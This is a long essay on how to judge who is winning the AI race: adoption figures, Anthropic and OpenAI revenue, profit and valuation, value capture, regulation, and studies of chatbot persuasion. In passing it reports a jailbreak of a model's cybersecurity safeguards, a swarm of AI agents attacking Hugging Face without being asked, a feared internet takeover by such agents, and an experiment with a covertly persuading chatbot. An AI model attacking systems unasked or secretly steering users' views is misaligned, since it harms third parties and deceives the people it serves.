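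The United States ranked slightly higher in the second quarter of 2026, at 21st with 33.0%, while the Emirates had reached 73.3%, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. The differences between these positions are small, with fewer than five percentage points between Austria in 18th place and Finland in 30th.

Countries also rank differently by total users than by the share of people who use AI. Microsoft estimated China's rate in early 2026 at only 16.4%, about half the American rate, while Chinese official statistics have put it much higher. Even on Microsoft's lower estimate, China would have over twice as many users as the United States, because it has more than four times as many working-age people. The Emirates, with a total population of around 11 million, are too small to compete on total users.

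| Unit | Figures | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Users of a chatbot | ChatGPT 1.2 billion a week, Gemini 1 billion a month | OpenAI |
| API tokens per minute, latest published | Google 22 billion, OpenAI over 15 billion | Google |
| Share of open-weight downloads, year to August 2025 | Chinese companies 17%, American companies 16% | China, narrowly |
| Share of working-age people using AI, second quarter of 2026 | Emirates 73.3%, United States 33.0% | United Arab Emirates |
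| Number of working-age users, early 2026 | China over twice the American total | China, of these two |

A country can use AI widely without benefiting much from it. South Korea climbed from 25th to 18th in AI adoption during 2025. Microsoft attributed the rise partly to government policy, much better Korean-language models, and a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. The craze brought in millions of first-time users but presumably did little for Korean productivity.

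Microsoft itself warns that usage rates do not show how much a country gains, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). The company also surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI. The benefits they perceived were linked more than twice as strongly to features of the organization, such as workplace culture and support from managers, as to their own attitudes and habits. The finding fits Ding's view that the hard part is reorganizing work around the technology, though it rests on workers' impressions rather than measured output.

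### Whether wide use lasts

Smith told the Senate that the fastest first mover would probably win the race to export AI. That is plausible only if early customers stay, and chatbot users have little reason to. Most chatbots are free, and a person can keep several on the same phone.

In India, the largest market for both ChatGPT and Claude, downloads of the Claude app rose more than fifteenfold in a year while ChatGPT's fell by 21%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Asianet Newsable. But Claude started from a much smaller base, and people who already have ChatGPT don't need to download it again. ChatGPT's worldwide total kept growing in 2026. The Indian figures show that new users are willing to try a rival, but they don't show that existing users are leaving ChatGPT.

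OpenAI is trying to keep users, for example by connecting ChatGPT to services such as Canva for design and Instacart for groceries. Switching is harder for businesses than for consumers. A software developer can often send requests to a different model by changing a few lines of code, but a bank that has tested and approved one model for handling loans must repeat much of that work for another. The Pentagon's reliance on a 20-month-old version of Claude is an extreme example of this difficulty.

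Customers are probably slowest to switch hardware. A country that fills a data center with Nvidia or Huawei chips has paid for them up front and has engineers who know how to program them, so it will normally keep using them for several years. If Sacks meant chips, an 80% share would be worth more than the same share of chatbot users.

DeepSeek gained ground in Africa because its chatbot is free and anyone may use and adapt its open-weight model, which removed cost and technical barriers. But DeepSeek has no way to keep the people who download its model, and they may later switch to one from Google.

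Easy switching between AI models is a problem only for the companies that sell them. A hospital that has reorganized its record-keeping around ChatGPT keeps most of the benefit if it moves to Gemini, and the threat of leaving helps it get a better price. If Ding is right about how countries rise, a country whose hospitals, factories and offices have learned to reorganize their work around AI could come out ahead without a leading AI company.

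## Winning by profit

To win by profit, a company must earn more than it spends. A company can win by adoption and still lose money. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, for example, but OpenAI has to pay for the computing behind every answer they get.

News reports use at least five measures of how AI companies are doing financially:

- Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a period, before costs.
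- Run-rate revenue is revenue over a few recent weeks, scaled up to a year.
- Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as computing, staff and research.
- Market value is the price of one share times the number of shares. It depends on what investors think the company will earn in future.
- Value capture is the part of a technology's economic value that one firm keeps as profit.

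The best test of a win is whether a company's operating profits over many years repay its investors with a better return than they could have earned elsewhere. Several companies could pass this test, or none. Airlines changed the world but earned their investors very little for much of their history.

Not every contestant aims only for profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

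### Why inventors keep so little

Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 of staff time reviewing a contract. It then switches to an AI system, pays the AI company $100, and spends another $100 on a lawyer who checks the result. The computing costs the AI company $60. The review used to take $1,000 of resources and now takes $160, so the AI has created $840 of value. The AI company keeps $40 of this, or just under 5%, and the law firm keeps $800.

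If a rival offers the same service for $70, the AI company has to match the price, and its share falls to $10, or about 1%. The AI is as useful as before, but the law firm now keeps $830. If other law firms use the same AI and compete for clients, most of that $830 will go to the clients as lower fees.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gains from new technology innovators keep across a whole economy. He used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the gains, profits would jump when productivity rose, and prices would fall much less than costs. Based on how profits and prices actually moved, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. They kept about 7% at first, but the extra profit shrank by about 20% a year,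 which would bring the 7% below 1% within ten years.

This is an indirect estimate of an average. Nordhaus did not add up the profits from particular inventions, and his measure of innovation includes many small improvements that nobody tried to charge for. A company with a strong patent can keep far more than 2.2%. Even a tiny share can be a lot of money. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. If AI added a tenth to that, 2.2% of the gain would be $88 billion a year, shared among all AI innovators.

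David Teece, who studies business strategy, explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why some innovators do much better than others. One reason is how easily rivals can imitate an invention, which depends on patents, secrecy and how hard it is to make. The other is who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and repair services. An innovator can rent such an asset cheaply if many firms offer it, but if only a few do, they can demand much of the profit.

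Teece's best-known case is the CT scanner. The British company EMI invented it, and the EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the work. But hospitals that buy a scanner also need training, support and repairs. General Electric was already good at providing these and soon overtook EMI, which left the business within a decade.

AI developers are in a weak position to profit because rivals can copy their methods within months. Developers also depend on advanced chips, huge data centers and access to business customers, and a few large companies control much of each. Google is better placed than Anthropic or OpenAI because it designs its own chips, owns data centers and already sells to businesses.

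Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to become less dependent on suppliers. OpenAI is developing its own chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips and equip dedicated data centers that other companies operate. Both approaches require a lot of money before anyone knows how much AI their customers will buy.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

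Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and most of its figures come from press reports.

| Period | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
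| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $22.4 billion |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, according to Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). Four times the third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. The run rate is higher mainly because sales were still growing.

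The formula also magnifies short-term changes. If customers spend an extra $100 million on usage in one busy month, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, even if they never do it again. This matters for Anthropic because usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express. Anthropic cautions that its run rate is not a forecast.

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026).

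Anthropic and OpenAI also count some sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, which keeps $16. Anthropic uses the gross method, reporting $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. Under the net method, which OpenAI uses for certain partner sales, a company reports $84 of revenue and doesn't list the $16 as an expense. Profit is the same either way, but the gross method makes the company look bigger.

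Booking partner sales net instead of gross would lower Anthropic's revenue only modestly. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If those proportions still held in the third quarter of 2026, net booking would have cut Anthropic's revenue from $17 billion to about $15.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The effect of gross booking on OpenAI's revenue can't be calculated, because OpenAI has not published how much its partners sell on its behalf. If they sell a lot and keep most of the money, the increase would be considerable.

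### Whether either company makes a profit

Depending on the measure, Anthropic made billions of dollars in the first nine months of 2026 or lost more than $100 billion.

| Measure, January to September 2026 | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | $4.1 billion profit |
| Operating income | $1.26 billion loss |
| Net income | $104.04 billion loss |

Anthropic's huge net loss is mostly an effect of its success. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, loans that investors can swap for shares. If a $1 billion note entitles its holder to shares that are now worth $3 billion, accountants record a $2 billion loss for the company, although it has paid out no cash. Such changes in the value of notes and similar instruments account for $94.32 billion of Anthropic's loss. Other shareholders do bear a cost, because the note holders get shares cheaply, but that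 cost does not show whether selling AI is profitable.

The adjusted figure, by contrast, overstates profit. Adjusted profit leaves out costs that a company considers unusual or does not pay in cash, and each company chooses which costs to exclude. Anthropic excludes the shares it gives its employees. These are a real cost, because Anthropic would have to pay higher salaries without them, and they are unusually valuable. Employees' options and stock awards were worth about $232.5 billion at the listing price, or nearly $44 million per employee on average, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*.

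The ordinary operating result is therefore the most useful of the three, and it is close to zero. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, so the underlying business may have made a small profit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls Anthropic profitable, partly because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* calls profitability a long way off, based on the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion. Mowshowitz is closer to the truth, though "roughly breaking even" describes the nine months more accurately.

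OpenAI seems to be further from making a profit than Anthropic, but it has not published accounts that would show by how much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its operating profit. OpenAI's investors can reasonably hope that spending on research and computing will bring profits later, but so far there is not much evidence either way.

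Anthropic has also promised to spend much more than it has earned. By the end of September it had about $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due within 12 months. About $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue. The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

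Anthropic sells computing, so this is less reckless than it sounds. In the third quarter it earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS. At that ratio, $106 billion of computing would support about $180 billion of sales. But the ratio had fallen from $2.08 a quarter earlier, and some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Including the money from its listing, Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would cover a little over two years of these commitments if it had no sales.

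### How quickly the order changed

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's. In June of that year, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* still described ChatGPT as the leader in scale, users and revenue. In December, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic moved ahead about six months later, in the second quarter of 2026, as PYMNTS reported.

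A lead in revenue can disappear this fast because the two companies are growing at very different rates. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's by 18%. At those rates, the slower-growing company would lose a threefold lead in less than five months.

Declaring Anthropic the winner now could be a mistake. Anyone who had declared OpenAI the winner at the end of 2025 would have been wrong by the summer. OpenAI grew slightly faster in the third quarter, by about 49% to Anthropic's 47%. Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then, but most of its customers pay by usage and can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic warns investors that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models.

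Growth was a better guide to the reversal than size, though, since Anthropic's run rate had already tripled between December 2024 and May 2025. According to Asianet Newsable, the investor Dan Niles attributes this growth to Anthropic's focus on businesses, which are willing to pay, while OpenAI focused on consumers, who are used to getting internet services free. His explanation is plausible, but a rival can copy that choice of customers, and Niles also sees price competition increasing and margins falling at both companies.

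### What Anthropic is worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company priced them at $83. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, and seven of Anthropic's business partners bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, according to Anthropic (2026). Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* put it at about $1.66 trillion on December 4.

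Anthropic seems to have lost 5% of its value between those dates, but its share price rose by 30%. The two changes differ because only the first report's valuation includes shares that had not been issued yet.

The values below are based on the share counts in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). They leave out 147 million shares that the banks running the sale bought soon afterward, which would add about 1%.

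| Shares counted | Number | At $83 (listing price) | At $97.17 (November 19) | At $126 (December 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 13.20 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $1.66 trillion |
| Plus employees' options and stock awards | 16.04 billion | $1.33 trillion | $1.56 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| Plus shares reserved for future awards | 18.09 billion | $1.50 trillion | $1.76 trillion | $2.28 trillion |

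The count of existing shares is best for comparing Anthropic with other listed companies. Adding the options and awards gives a better idea of how many shares will eventually split the profits, since employees can buy shares through their options for $2.91 on average. The largest count is the least useful, because it includes about 2 billion shares that Anthropic has not awarded to anyone. Even financial data services can confuse the counts. On the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares next to a market value that implied about 13.2 billion.

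Based on existing shares, Anthropic is worth more than OpenAI, which Asianet Newsable reports is valued at $1.27 trillion in private trading. But market value is a poor test of who has won. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed at $126 nine days later. That rise added about $690 billion to the company's value, although its business can hardly have changed that much.

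A high share price helps a company raise money for computing, and it has already made some people rich. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. The people who bought those shares will do well only if profits follow. For the company to be worth 30 times its annual profit, for example, Anthropic would have to earn about $55 billion a year. If it kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the value it created, its products would have to create about $2.5 trillion of value a year. That is about 6% of Anthropic's estimate for all knowledge work, which is possible but very hard to reach. Investors must be betting on enormous gains from AI, on Anthropic keeping an unusually large share of them, or on both.

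### Who gets the money

Nvidia, a chipmaker, now earns the biggest profits from AI. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is more than twice the combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, which fits Teece's account, since AI developers need advanced chips and have few other suppliers.

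Nvidia has committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity. If demand for AI chips fell, it would face some of the same problem as Anthropic, though it would have far larger profits to absorb the loss.

The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in that quarter. They use some of this computing power themselves and rent out the rest. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, resellers and rivals, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google for cloud services and at least $110 billion to Amazon, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*.

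Amazon could gain even more as an owner. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon's convertible notes give it a claim on 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. At $126 a share, that claim is worth about $232 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can do well whichever comes out ahead.

Some of this money goes in a circle. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic is spending heavily on their chips and data centers. If a supplier invests $5 billion in a developer that then buys $5 billion of its chips, the supplier reports higher sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic also earned $33.2 billion in nine months, which shows real demand. Still, chip sales far exceed what the leading model developers earn. Nvidia's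 current profits will last only if AI eventually brings in enough to justify what Nvidia's customers are spending.

A rough calculation shows that little may be left for the developer. Suppose a business spends $100 on Claude through Amazon. Amazon keeps $16 if its fee matches the 2025 average. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio, computing costs another $59. That leaves $25 for research, salaries and everything else, which was not enough to cover those costs in the third quarter. If half of the computing money went to Nvidia, Nvidia would make about $17 in profit. The half is a guess, and is too high for work that Anthropic runs on chips from Google or Amazon.

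The business that spent the $100 may be the biggest winner, but its gain does not appear in any AI company's accounts. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the 12 months to September. They have increased their spending rapidly, which suggests they think AI is worth more to them than it costs, although some could be experimenting or afraid of falling behind. If Nordhaus's estimate is even roughly right for AI, most of the value will go to these customers and, as competition forces them to lower their prices, to the people who buy from them.

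## Winning by impact and influence

If customers keep most of the value of AI, an AI company's profits are a poor measure of how much it has changed the world. A contestant that cares about that change could try to win by impact, the difference its work makes to the world, or by influence, the ability to shape what others choose or can do.

To tell impact from influence, it helps to ask what would happen if the contestant changed its mind. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that halves the cost of running AI models, and every company adopts it. The impact is large, but the researcher has no influence over those companies because the method can't be taken back. A cloud company that stores a hospital's records may have had little impact, since a competitor would have done the job just as well. But it has influence because the hospital now depends on it and would have to take a threat to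 cut off service seriously.

Impact and influence are not the same as adoption or profit. DeepSeek has many users but cannot control what people do with a model they have downloaded. A regulator may have a lot of influence over AI with no users and no profit. Impact can also be bad. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic, its impact would be enormous, but nobody would say the company had won.

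### The transformer

Google's invention of the transformer had a large impact but gave the company little influence. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. The best translation programs at the time mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so developers can spread the training over many chips. The researchers trained their larger version in three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat the previous best results in English-to-German translation.

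The speed mattered more than the translations because it let developers train much bigger models on much more text. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer". All eight authors eventually left Google, and several founded companies. Google patented the design in the United States but has let rivals use it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from products that depend on it.

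Google has also profited from the transformer. It uses transformers in its search engine and in Gemini, owns part of Anthropic, and rents computing to it. But it earns this money mainly because it has data centers, chips and customers, as Teece's theory would predict. Inventing the transformer gave Google no control over OpenAI. If Google had kept the design secret, it might have gained more influence, but the transformer would probably have had less impact.

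The size of the impact depends on what would have happened without the paper. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the key mechanism, called attention, in 2014. Facebook researchers published a different way to process words in parallel a month before Google's paper. Another laboratory might well have found something like the transformer within a few years. If so, Google brought modern AI forward by a few years, which is a huge impact but much smaller than making modern AI possible.

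### Control of something others depend on

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how governments get influence from international networks. Networks for bank payments or internet traffic tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to connect where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut off its opponents, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure, and Iran then found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

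A closed AI model could be a chokepoint too, since customers have to send their requests to the developer's servers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

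The U.S. order to Anthropic restricted foreign access to AI models more broadly than any previous American government had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), although earlier controls covered chips and supercomputers. The government apparently issued it because of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified Amazon as the partner that had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic.

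The suspension lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report any malicious activity.

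These promises may matter more than the suspension did. The duty to report resembles the panopticon effect, and the promise about future models gives the government a say in their release. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without a formal order, though Sam Altman complained about the government "picking the customers".

So Anthropic built the models, but Washington decided who could use them. The case is still weaker than SWIFT. A bank that loses SWIFT has few other options, while a company that lost Fable 5 could use an older Claude model, a rival's model or an open-weight one. The order also hit American customers, which makes it harder to repeat. The government got its concessions from an American company, whereas Farrell and Newman were mainly interested in how one country pressures another. Nothing in June 2026 showed that Washington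 could make a foreign government change its policy by threatening to take Claude away.

### Writing the rules

The European Union has no company at the top of the capability rankings, but it has about 450 million consumers, and companies that want to sell to them must follow its rules. Its main AI law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

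The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the largest models (by default, those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations) must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

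European rules often spread beyond Europe. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. If it is cheaper to make one product than two, a company will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. This applies only partly to AI. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model that Americans use. But a developer can also withhold models from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming the regulations.

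Companies' behavior has been mixed too. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The companies that signed had mostly published similar safety policies already, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed what they do. The EU may have had more effect on other lawmakers. South Korea, for example, passed an AI law after the EU did, and it also puts stricter duties on riskier uses.

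Industry and Washington also put pressure on Europe. In November 2025, after complaints from both, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. Europe's influence over AI companies depends on its willingness to enforce its rules even if some products arrive late or not at all.

### Setting the agenda

A contestant can also have influence by getting others to take up a subject. Dario Amodei tried this on September 12, 2026, with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable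 swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Anthropic committed on its own to one of his proposals, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The international coordination he asked for would include authoritarian governments if possible, and would not mean that companies stopped training models.

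Some rival chiefs who endorsed the essay promised less than others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Elon Musk's whole endorsement, "Dario is right," which committed him to nothing. Demis Hassabis said the details still needed work and linked the essay to Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body. Altman's promise to accept evaluators is the most significant response, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

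It is less clear that Amodei set this agenda. Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei used the statement's phrase and linked to it. The employees and the Hugging Face attack may have done more than he did to draw attention to the subject, although it took a chief executive to make the employees' request a company commitment.

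There is also a commercial reason to be suspicious of Amodei's call. Critics cited in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) say that such rules would entrench Anthropic. By September it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and a leading company could benefit from an agreement that slows everyone down. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere or wrong about the danger, but it gives rivals a reason to agree in public without slowing down.

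The launches that followed suggest that they kept going, and so did Anthropic. The cheap model it released in October was consistent with the essay, but the progress in November is harder to reconcile with it. The top score on the Intelligence Index rose by seven points in the three weeks to November 17, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set the new record. The companies may have trained these models largely before the essay came out, and progress might have been faster without it. So far, though, Amodei has visibly changed what the other chiefs say but not how fast anyone improves their models.

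### Persuasion by chatbot

Companies whose chatbots talk to a billion people might be able to influence them directly. The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The debaters who served as human persuaders chose the topics, were paid for hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

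| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

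In another experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

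These participants had all agreed to a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

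The eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. On the researchers' more general measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034).

The large effect of the open conversation fits the results from the UK. The difference is probably in how much argument people were exposed to, because a chatbot that argues about economic policy only when someone mentions it may rarely do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into a debate.

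In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also says that getting attention is the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is cheaper, but not revolutionary. The 2026 American midterm elections provide similar evidence. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm sent over 3 million AI-assisted texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. That is roughly one conversation for every 86 texts.

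CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that campaigns also spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, mostly on the Republican side, and that the Democrats won easily. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the ads were mostly doctored or absurd images and videos, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. That is too confident, since people who successfully run a secret campaign have no reason to announce it.

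Small effects could still matter for a company with enough users. If ChatGPT moved opinion by 1 percentage point among its 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million people would change sides. But an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from none in a study of 3,160 people split into three groups. A company that tried to shift opinion this way would also risk a leak that hurt it far more than the influence helped.

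A company can also affect opinion without a secret campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all use the same few models, the developers could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute found a small example when they recreated the social network X's feature for explaining posts. Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers traced this to one instruction telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*.

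The same researchers asked models from several companies to improve people's posts without changing the meaning. The models tended to shift the posts in similar directions, for example toward gun control and away from the death penalty. If nobody at the companies chose that shift, the companies had impact but not influence. The instruction to Grok gives X influence, because X can rewrite it at any time. In both cases the effect on public opinion is uncertain, since the researchers simulated how small shifts would add up across a network.

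### Whether anyone is winning on influence

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. An experiment can measure this because a control group shows what people would otherwise have done. Researchers cannot measure the influence of the AI Act or Amodei's essay this way, because they cannot observe a Europe without the Act or an autumn of 2026 without the essay.

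Even good measurements would be hard to combine, because there is no sensible way to say how many points of public opinion equal 18 days of control over who can use Fable 5. Measurements are also hard to combine within a single channel, such as political persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found the Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and the companies' total influence would also depend on how often people ask for political advice and what the companies want them to believe.

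Nobody can name an overall winner on influence, but narrower claims are possible if they specify who influenced whom, and about what. For example, in June 2026 the US government had more influence than Anthropic over who could use Anthropic's best models. Europe has more influence over AI companies than its own AI industry would give it.

These leads may not last, because people who feel controlled look for alternatives. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Japan invested in an Australian mining company and found ways to use less of these metals. Over the next decade or so, Japan cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%, which gradually weakened China's influence but left Japan still dependent on it.

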